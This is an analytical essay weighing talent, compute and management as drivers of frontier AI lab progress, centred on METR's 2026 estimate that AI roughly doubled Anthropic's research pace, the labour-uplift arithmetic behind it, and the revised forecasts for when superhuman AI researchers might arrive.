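OpenAI lost many of its leaders in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, left in May. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in September, along with Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, another research leader. If a lab depends on a few people at the top, these departures should have hurt OpenAI.

OpenAI released o1 in the month Murati left, but that is weak evidence of how the company would do without its old leaders, since Sutskever is listed among o1's foundational contributors. Its position two years later is better evidence. OpenAI has lost the lead it had with GPT-4, which was the longest of any model on Epoch AI's index. The departures of 2024 can't easily explain that, because Anthropic had already produced a model comparable to GPT-4 in March 2024, two months before Sutskever left.

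An earlier group of departures may have mattered more. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Four of the ten people who wrote the 2020 scaling-laws paper were among the founders. Less than six years later, Anthropic had the top model on the October index, with a much smaller compute budget than OpenAI's. This case fits the elite view better than any other. But Anthropic needed about three years to catch up, and by 2024 it was spending $2.5 billion a year on cloud compute. The founders' reputation presumably helped them raise that money, so their judgement and the chips both contributed to the result.

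Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, started in February 2025 with about 30 people, many of them from OpenAI. It released its first model trained from scratch 17 months later. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) reports that the model uses 41 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, so the first stage of training took about 1.1 × 10^25 calculations, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for R1. About 5,000 H100 chips could do that in nine weeks. A company with $2 billion could pay for many such runs, so the price of the final run can't have been the main obstacle.

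Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 31 on the index, 18 points more than its small predecessor. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the gain to improvements at every stage of training. The model also writes about four times as much per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), so some of the gain comes from using more compute to answer. The score is close to those of DeepSeek and Zhipu but 27 points below Anthropic's. An able team got a new company to the level of established Chinese labs in under two years, which is impressive. But if a few excellent people were most of what a frontier lab needs, one would expect a much higher score.

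Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, isn't yet evidence for either side. It had about 20 employees in early 2025 and planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Artificial Analysis mentions no model from the company in its write-up of the October ranking. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the company's research compute was closer to its rivals' than their budgets suggest, because the rivals spend so much on serving customers and spread the rest over many projects. He also said that the field had returned to an age of research, in which new ideas matter more than scaling up. If the company matches the leaders, it will be much clearer evidence for the elite view than Anthropic, whose founders had billions to spend on compute.

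### Why the cases are hard to compare

The best researchers tend to go where the chips and the money are. According to Epoch AI, researchers early in their careers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for differences in prices. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in the summer of 2025, and Zoph, who had helped found Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. So when a lab with many chips does well, part of the credit may belong to people who came for the chips. Talent also helps labs get chips, since famous founders find it much easier to raise money for them.

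Followers' results also depend on the leaders' work. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines started from published methods that took other companies years of experiments to develop, so their scores show what a small team can do after others have done much of the research. If every lab had been limited to DeepSeek's budget, there might have been no o1 to follow, and DeepSeek's own progress could have been slower. The ranking therefore can't show how fast the whole field would move with less compute.

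The effect of management is even harder to isolate. A lab that wastes its chips may lack good engineers, or its managers may have set a deadline that left no time to do the work properly. Meta changed its leaders at the same time as its researchers. Anthropic may have overtaken richer competitors because its founders had better research taste, or because it concentrated on fewer products.

Models also score higher on the index when they use more compute to answer. Anthropic's top model scored 58 at its highest effort setting but only 35 at its lowest, where each task cost about a tenth as much. That lower score was three points above the best results from DeepSeek and Zhipu. The index covers only models that companies have let outsiders test, so a lab holding back a stronger model looks weaker than it is.

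Finally, eight labs are too few to separate the effects of talent, compute, engineering, copying and management, and their positions change within months. In April 2026, xAI would have looked like proof that chips can't replace good leadership, but in August it would have looked like proof of the opposite. Following one lab over time avoids some of these problems, because management and access to other companies' work usually vary less within a lab than between labs.

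## What the speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 shows

Outsiders have studied one lab, Anthropic, especially closely. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people there studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

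### About twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

Most of the public evidence for the speed-up comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

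That figure depends a good deal on method. Other ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this estimate may be lower because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later gain, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

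Adding unreleased models, on the other hand, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, in an otherwise steady trend. The internal models made that reading much harder to defend.

The old rate was already fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on the public index sped up by 90% in April 2024, just after METR's baseline begins, and links this to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI could do very little AI research in 2024, so labs can nearly double their pace by finding a productive new kind of training. A second doubling therefore isn't enough to show that AI caused it.

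OpenAI also shows signs of a speed-up. On 24 November METR discussed the company's figures on how badly its models predict text during pretraining. This error had fallen several times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A company can't easily reduce this error by preparing for particular tests, but larger training runs also lower it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. That removes the simplest rival explanation, that the company just began training much bigger models. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

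Readers can't check the reasons for that guess, because Anthropic redacted them. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

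Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. The company's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read a private version that gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic judged that estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

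The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. The company must measure that doubling against the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

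### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster they would have to be.

Faster researchers speed up only software progress. If software accounted for two thirds of the old pace, as Greenblatt assumes, it has to go 2.5 times as fast for the total to double (⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2). If it accounted for half, it has to go three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

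Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight in software progress, so the labour required rises with the square of that progress. Doubling software progress requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Greenblatt's formula gives labour a little more weight, so the figures fall to about 3.5 and 7.4 times.

Cotra then adjusts for the faster pace using up easy improvements sooner. Growth in staff and chips used to make up for ideas getting harder to find, but Anthropic can't hire people faster than before. After several months at the new pace, AI therefore has to give researchers a bigger uplift just to maintain it. Cotra guesses that they need an uplift of about ten today, with "substantially more or less" plausible.

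This last adjustment can make a large difference. Suppose the old pace required people and chips together to grow 2.5-fold a year, which roughly fits the growth of frontier labs if the parallelisation exponent is 0.75. Suppose also that software progress is now 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour uplift of 6.25. If the acceleration has already produced as much extra software progress as the old pace would have produced in three months, the required uplift rises to about ten. With six months' worth of extra progress, it rises to about 16.

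The starting figure matters at least as much. The table leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas, gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, and assumes that software supplied two thirds of the old pace:

| Overall pace, relative to the old one | Labour uplift if AI caused the whole speed-up | Labour uplift if AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| 1.4× | 2.6× | 2.2× |
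| 1.9× | 5.5× | 4.3× |
| 3× | 16× | 12× |

METR wouldn't be surprised by either the first or the last of these paces, and the uplifts they imply differ more than sixfold. An uplift of ten fits METR's central estimate, but someone who puts more trust in the comparison with all developers should expect an uplift of two or three.

### What staff report and what trials measure

Cotra's figure "lines up surprisingly well" with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say internal models give them an uplift of about 12. But people are poor at judging how much AI helps them.

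The best-known evidence for this is a METR trial from 2025, in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up. METR began a second trial to see how the effect was changing, but couldn't get reliable results. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that developers had come to depend on AI so much that they refused to work without it, which left no proper comparison group. Posts claiming that the second trial found an 18% gain are therefore misleading.

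In February Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because it had too few respondents, offered answers that were too coarse and framed its questions badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR objects to such surveys because the answers are unreliable, not because they always exaggerate what AI can do, since this one seemed to show that AI could do less than people feared. Informal reports of a twelvefold uplift are presumably no more reliable.

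Respondents may also mean different things by "uplift". When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* explains how such gaps arise when people change what they work on. For example, an engineer might use AI to build ten charts in the time one used to take, when only one was needed. The "12" at Anthropic could be a fair estimate of how much faster people do their current tasks and still be several times too high as an estimate of how much more useful research they produce.

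The same workers thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. These numbers make a tenfold uplift at Anthropic look high, but they don't contradict it, because most people outside Anthropic have weaker models than its staff do.

In November METR tried a method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned people to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

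This compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so Fable 5's uplift over working without AI must be larger if Opus 4.6 helped at all. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast. For Fable 5 to make them ten times as fast, Opus 4.6 must have made them about 5.5 times as fast. The task also suits AI unusually well because it gives immediate feedback on whether the script runs faster. Anthropic's researchers spend part of their week on work without such feedback, which should lower their uplift, although their better internal models should raise it.

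### Claude's share of the code and the research

Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae reported both figures from the company's October securities filing.

Code is a poor measure of research. Kwa considered an earlier, eightfold increase in July and concluded that it implied a more than twofold uplift for researchers, but acknowledged that some of the extra code might add nothing, for instance because people enjoy having AI write it. How much research the extra code produces depends on how important code is relative to the rest of a researcher's work. 45 times the code would mean 6.7 times the useful research if research grew with the square root of the amount of code, and 3.6 times if it grew with the cube root.

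Kwa also guessed that an uplift of about 3.5 would double Anthropic's overall research progress, and that this might happen within the next year. METR reported the doubling four months later. Kwa's figure is much lower than Cotra's, partly because it leaves out gains from extra compute. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 3.5 is enough to double software progress, but doubling all progress takes 5.3.

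In September Anthropic published an estimate of how much AI research and development Claude leads, rather than helps with. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude models made the ratings used in the estimate, and people still supervised the work.

If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research labour would be only about 1.35 times as fast. A much larger speed-up has to come mainly from the tasks that people still lead. According to Globaia, METR used a different method and also found that the speed-up came mostly from AI assisting researchers. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers did report "signs of life".

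### Adding chips to match faster researchers

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than it used to. Tadepalli expects Anthropic to have increased its compute faster than before, because faster researchers make each chip more useful.

If every additional chip costs the same as the last, the best response in Greenblatt's formula is simple. A lab whose researchers become K times as productive should also use K times as much experiment compute, which raises software progress by

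K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Because the labour and compute terms multiply, credit is usually split in proportion to their logarithms, which gives labour 55% and compute 45%. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and the rest to other causes. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, shows that splitting that 80% in the same proportions gives AI 44% and experiment compute 36%.

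The assumption of a constant price is the weak point, as Tadepalli accepts. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them from training and customers, and it was short enough of compute in 2026 to rent a whole data centre from SpaceX. If each further chip costs more than the last, the company should stop adding them sooner, and more of the credit goes to AI. The next table applies the same reasoning to a lab whose researchers become four times as productive:

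| Rise in the cost of one more chip each time compute doubles | Experiment compute the lab should use | AI's share of the gain from AI and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4× | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 2.8× | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 2.0× | 72% | 57% |
| 150% | 1.5× | 81% | 64% |
| 300% | 1.3× | 85% | 68% |

Tadepalli stresses that the cost would have to rise steeply, about 2.5-fold with every doubling, for AI to account for 80% of the acceleration. But AI accounts for more than half once the cost rises by just 15% with every doubling. A rise of that size seems quite likely in a year when the largest labs were competing for chips. AI's share is lower if labour and compute are complements. Tadepalli calculates that it would then stay below 75% even if the cost quadrupled with every doubling.

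Anthropic might also have moved its chips too slowly to follow the formula. For this delay to justify giving AI 80% of the credit, the company would need to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because the lab presumably discusses how to use its compute every month.

METR's figure would also be nearly right if labour's weight were 0.9 instead of 0.55. Tadepalli replies that labs spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests a weight below 0.55. This reply is weaker than it looks, because budgets reflect the value of hiring more people rather than the value of making existing staff faster.

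Anthropic's spending is a rough check on whether the extra chips existed. Its cloud bill grew about 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025. At that rate, the company would have been spending about $21 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. You's estimate of its compute and infrastructure spending is close to $40 billion a year, nearly twice that. Some of the money went on serving customers, and the two figures may not cover the same costs, so compute for experiments could have risen by more or less than this comparison suggests.

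Anthropic might have bought the extra chips for experiments even if its researchers had worked no faster. The writer Benjamin Todd found in the spring that the company's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and pointed out that more revenue means more money for compute (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

Cotra's estimate falls considerably if Anthropic also had extra experiment compute. With equal weights and three extra months' worth of progress, as in the example above, Anthropic needs an uplift of ten only if experiment compute stayed on its old path. It needs about five if compute rose 1.9-fold above that path, in line with total spending, and about three if compute rose as much as labour. An uplift of three to five is also easier to reconcile with METR's surveys and its test of Fable 5.

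METR and Tadepalli may disagree less than their percentages suggest. On Tadepalli's charitable reading, METR credited AI with the effects of the added chips because the chips were worth adding only once AI had made researchers faster. AI would then have caused most of the acceleration, even though much of it came through compute. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to slow AI progress. Suppose experiment compute and AI's contribution to research each rose 2.5-fold, and together made software progress 2.5 times as fast. If Anthropic had kept experiment compute on its old path, software progress would have been about 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast instead of twice.

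### Code, ideas and chips at Anthropic

One researcher at Anthropic said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". "No longer" implies that code used to be a bottleneck, which is good evidence for the view that the whole engineering workforce matters. AI took over much of the ordinary engineering, and overall progress sped up. If writing and fixing code had never held the lab back, AI that was mainly good at those tasks should have made little difference.

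The trend may not continue, because faster coding helps people less once they no longer have to wait for code. Further gains then depend on AI taking over some of the other work or on more compute.

In the same remark, the employee named compute as a remaining limit, and other employees described habits that use a lot of it. One said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said AI let them try many more experiments at the same time. Running ten experiments at once takes roughly ten times as many chips as running one, so a lab that works this way will want more compute for experiments even if it had enough before.

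METR nevertheless saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the following 12 months. Tadepalli thinks this is true because Anthropic can obtain more compute. If so, chips matter a great deal to the pace but don't yet cap it, and the cap will depend on how much the company can pay and how many chips its suppliers can deliver. Labour and chips both grew quickly during the year, so it can't show what would have happened with abundant labour and a fixed stock of chips. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution differ widely on that case.

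The speed-up is harder to explain if a few top researchers set the pace of progress. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. On a strong version of this view, better execution without better judgement should have sped up progress only a little. METR's central estimate is that the pace doubled, although its lowest estimates, near 1.1 times the earlier pace, would still fit.

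The speed-up is compatible with a more moderate version of the view that top researchers set the pace. People at Anthropic still chose which ideas to pursue, and if AI let the best researchers spend less time on code and more on those choices, their judgement may have produced much of the gain. The company's staff still say that ideas are among the things they are short of. Trying ten ideas at once can partly make up for not knowing which is best, but it uses more compute than choosing well.

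METR's measurements may also understate how scarce judgement is. They mostly cover well-specified tasks with clear answers, where an experiment soon shows whether a change worked, so developers can improve models by running many quick attempts. Progress on work whose value takes months to become clear would depend more on choosing the right direction in advance, and the assessment provides much less evidence about how fast that progress is.

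## What each answer implies for forecasts of partial automation

Suppose AI makes all of a lab's engineering ten times as fast and changes nothing else. People still choose experiments and interpret results at their old speed, and the lab has the same chips. Forecasters can still disagree about how much faster the lab's research will go, because they disagree about whose time was limiting its pace.

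### One speed-up, three forecasts

If all staff labour counts and 60% of it is engineering, cutting 60 hours of engineering to 6 reduces 100 hours of work to 46, because the 40 hours of research remain. Labour is then about 2.2 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, which raises labour to the power of 0.55, software progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast.

If only top researchers' time counts and they spend 20% of it on engineering, 100 hours of their work now takes 82 hours. That makes their work about 1.2 times as fast, but software progress only 1.1 times as fast.

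If compute alone sets the pace, engineers get experiments ready sooner and the experiments wait longer for chips. Nothing else changes.

| What limits the lab | Speed of the labour that counts | Software progress | Overall progress | Software progress if engineering took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff labour, 60% engineering | 2.2× | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.7× |
| Top researchers' time, 20% engineering | 1.2× | 1.1× | 1.1× | 1.1× |
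| Compute alone | no effect | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The first two rows depend on how people spend their time, which labs could find out. One of the researchers Owen interviewed thought AI could automate 60% of their work, but the 20% for top researchers is a guess. If top researchers spend half their time on engineering, software progress would be 1.4 times as fast, close to the figure for the whole staff. The people who monitored GPT-4's training run included some of OpenAI's most senior researchers, so 20% may be too low.

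Few people hold the compute view in this pure form, and it became harder to defend in 2026. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic counts against the idea that extra labour barely helps, since growth in training compute didn't speed up. He doesn't think it tests milder versions, in which compute caps progress at several times today's pace. The pure version could still be right, because Anthropic's experiment compute may have grown unusually fast. If it rose to 1.9 times its earlier trend, roughly as the company's total spending did, and software progress depended on nothing else, overall progress would be about 1.6 times as fast without any help from AI.

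### Why the gains come late

If AI made every research task ten times as fast, including the choice of experiments, software progress would become about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55) and overall progress about 2.7 times as fast. This holds whether all staff labour counts or only top researchers' time, since everyone's work speeds up equally. The two views give different forecasts for partial automation, before AI has sped up every task this much.

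Imagine that research consists of five tasks, each taking a fifth of people's time, and that progress needs all five in fixed proportions. AI learns to do them ten times as fast, one after another:

| Tasks AI has sped up | Labour | Software progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1× |
| One | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| Two | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Three | 2.2× | 1.5× |
| Four | 3.6× | 2.0× |
| All five | 10× | 3.5× |

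Speeding up the last task raises the pace of work more than speeding up the other four combined. Once AI has sped up four tasks, 100 hours of work takes 28, and people spend 20 of those hours on the fifth. Faster AI widens this gap. If it did each task a hundred times as fast, labour would be 4.8 times as fast after four tasks and 100 times as fast after all five.

AI is learning to write code long before it learns to choose research directions. If top researchers' judgement is the scarce input, years of impressive AI coding should change the pace of progress only a little, with a large jump once AI can choose research directions too. Slow progress before then would be weak evidence against a later jump. The jump could also be larger than the table suggests, because AI might choose better experiments as well as choose them faster.

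### A model with all three inputs

The AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's forecasting tool, combines the coding done by people and AI with experiment compute to estimate how much experimental work a lab gets through. It then multiplies this estimate by the lab's research taste, so doubling taste doubles the research done with the same coders and chips. Adding more coding labour on the same chips helps less and less. Better software and larger training runs raise effective compute, which produces AI with more coding skill and better taste, and that AI then contributes to further research.

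This structure is why the group forecasts two milestones separately. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, is AI good enough that a lab would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. It must do all the coding and match a top team at choosing directions, designing experiments and interpreting results. A lab that reached the first milestone could have almost unlimited code and still depend on people to decide what to run.

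Forecasters also have much better data on coding than on judgement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive using three methods, based on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers. The three methods gave similar dates.

Their preferred method, coding uplift, uses a short calculation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put current uplift at 2, guessed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If current uplift is instead 4, as in an Anthropic staff survey, reaching 20 would take only about 13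 months.

Kokotajlo's overall median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had reported in April of that year that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough to lower his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder must be able to handle from three years of human work to one.

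In August the three forecasters also compared reality with *AI 2027*, the scenario their group had published in April 2025, and judged that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted.

### The November revision

Less than three months later, they concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI's effect on research was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. The scenario reaches that speed about five months later, in April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

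In Greenblatt's formula, overall AI progress becomes 1.7 times as fast only if software progress becomes about twice as fast, which requires a labour uplift of about 3.7. Faster engineering alone wouldn't achieve that in the worked example, where all staff labour became only 2.5 times as fast even when engineering took no time. Tenfold faster engineering would be enough only if engineering made up at least 81% of the labour that counts. So if METR's estimates are right, AI must be speeding up much more than coding, or engineering must matter more than most researchers think, or some of the gain must have come through extra chips.

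All the forecasters who signed the November update now expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The update uses several methods to date SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Simulations from the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
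| Steady growth in AI's research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much R&D uplift each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index adds | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's R&D is automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in labour uplift, as staff report it | Mid-2028 |

The two dates in the second row depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The dates in the third row depend on how much AI had already helped a year earlier. The estimates based on automation at Anthropic, steady growth in taste, and staff reports all assume that automation causes no further acceleration, but they still give dates before the end of 2028.

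To get the February date, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The model gave such futures a very low probability, so the date comes from a small and unusual set of simulations. If the model was wrong about why AI would speed up research, even simulations that match the November speed-up could become inaccurate soon afterwards. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moves SAR later, because most of the simulations this excludes had been accelerating faster than that.

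In the median simulation that matched, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The model assumes that AI's taste improves by about three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, which is roughly the gap between a median researcher and the best in a thousand. At double that pace, AI would close the gap in about six months, so a date in early 2027 follows almost directly from the starting point.

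Direct tests of taste, such as *TASTE*, mostly give little support for that starting point. P-Zero's results on checkable tasks support it more, and newer models may have better taste. Anyone who thinks AI's taste was clearly below the median researcher's in September should expect SAR later than February.

### What the forecasters may have got wrong

Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors looked for the cause of the miss in the model's settings and structure, but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding AI that is just short of the Automated Coder milestone. In August Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at 2, well below the 3.7 that Greenblatt's formula requires across all research labour, so AI may have become very useful to engineers much earlier than he thought. Davidson mentions better AI performance on research itself as another possibility.

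The forecasters may also have credited AI with the effects of extra chips. Their model follows a fixed projection of compute growth that doesn't respond to faster progress, according to someone who wrote a variant of it. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to add experiment compute as its researchers got faster. If so, some of the progress that the model attributes to coding and taste came from chips. If AI alone accounted for half of a 1.9-fold acceleration on a log scale, its effect would be about 1.4-fold instead of 1.7-fold. That would have been much closer to the August model's prediction, and the dates based on the larger figure would move later.

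The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. METR's public report gives only part of the evidence for that guess, so outsiders who accept the SAR dates are largely trusting METR's judgement.

Other forecasters drew weaker conclusions from the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though Mowshowitz would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. Davidson moved towards much earlier full automation, but only moderately changed his view of whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

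Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts like these overstate what AI does in real work. Forecasters can use capability scores to estimate the length of task AI should complete 80% of the time. Naam found those estimates were 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI reports from its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027* was off by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This criticism applies most to dates that depend on task length, which most of the November methods don't use. But it suggests that AI does much worse at messy work, such as choosing research directions, than at benchmark tasks.

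*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the AI Futures Model that separates two kinds of taste. One is skill at picking small experiments whose results will hold up at larger scale, which a lab can check by running the larger experiment. The other is skill at picking measurements that reflect what people actually want from a model, which is much harder to check. In this model, if both improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI overtakes top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation, the date is February 2029.

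The rate of half a standard deviation is an assumption, so the later date isn't an independent forecast. But someone who accepts nearly everything else in the AI Futures Model can still get a date 20 months later if they expect judgement about hard-to-measure goals to improve slowly.

### When acceleration keeps itself going

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace may not double again. A lab could get one large boost from automated engineering and then progress steadily at the new speed. Cunningham and colleagues ask when acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute.

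Better algorithms affect the search for further algorithms in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the search. In the paper's baseline model, acceleration sustains itself if

a + (b × c) > 1

If existing algorithms get 1% better, a is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements, leaving aside any help from more capable AI, and b is the percentage gain in AI capability. The third term, c, is the percentage gain in the rate of new improvements from 1% more capability. The total effect, a + bc, must exceed 1 for the algorithms' percentage growth to speed up, because the rate of improvement must grow faster than the algorithms themselves.

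Suppose a is 0.6, b is 1 and c is 0.3. The total is 0.9, so each round of improvement makes the next slower in percentage terms. If c were 0.5, the total would be 1.1 and progress would keep accelerating. Most arguments about bottlenecks concern the size of c, which is small if better AI still needs people with taste to direct it, or if a shortage of chips delays its experiments. c can also shrink as AI improves, so a self-sustaining acceleration may later stop.

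Using data available in September, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise R&D productivity by at least 15%. From the uplift that engineers reported, they roughly estimated that each point since coding agents appeared had actually raised it by about 9%. That isn't enough, though they found signs that the gain per point was rising.

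METR's report, which appeared seven weeks later, found that Anthropic's version of the index had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15. If a point means the same on both indexes, and AI took researchers from no uplift to the tenfold uplift Cotra guesses in a single year at that pace, uplift would still have grown by an average of only about 8% per point. At 15% per point, 29 points would give a nearly 58-fold uplift. So the index's pace could double, and uplift could even reach tenfold, while the loop still can't sustain itself.

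But the uplift from each point could have risen recently. If most of the uplift came from the last few points, each of those added far more than the 8% average. The AI Futures Project argues in its November update that each point has recently been adding a larger factor of uplift. Davidson also concludes that higher capability produces much more research labour than he used to think. He is less sure how much progress the extra labour would produce, because compute could still limit it.

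Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI's ability to improve its own training methods could accelerate without AI getting much better at other work. The forecast dates for AI replacing AI researchers and for AI replacing most experts could then be years apart.

### More AI researchers, or more capable ones

Tadepalli divides AI's contribution to research into capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it does per chip on those tasks. Higher efficiency is like having more AI researchers on the same hardware. In many older models of research, capability and efficiency are interchangeable. Taken literally, these models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

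In Tadepalli's model, AI research can accelerate without more chips or people only if AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both grow fast enough. Greater efficiency doesn't help with tasks AI can't do. If AI can do more tasks but its total capacity for work stays the same, it has to spread that capacity over more tasks.

However many AI researchers a lab has, its research can't exceed a limit set by the tasks only people can do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the limit as a multiple of what people could do alone is

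(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The next table compares the limits when tasks can't replace one another at all, as in the worked example, and when they can to the extent Tadepalli assumes:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if tasks can't replace one another (σ = 0) | Limit at Tadepalli's value (σ = 0.61) |
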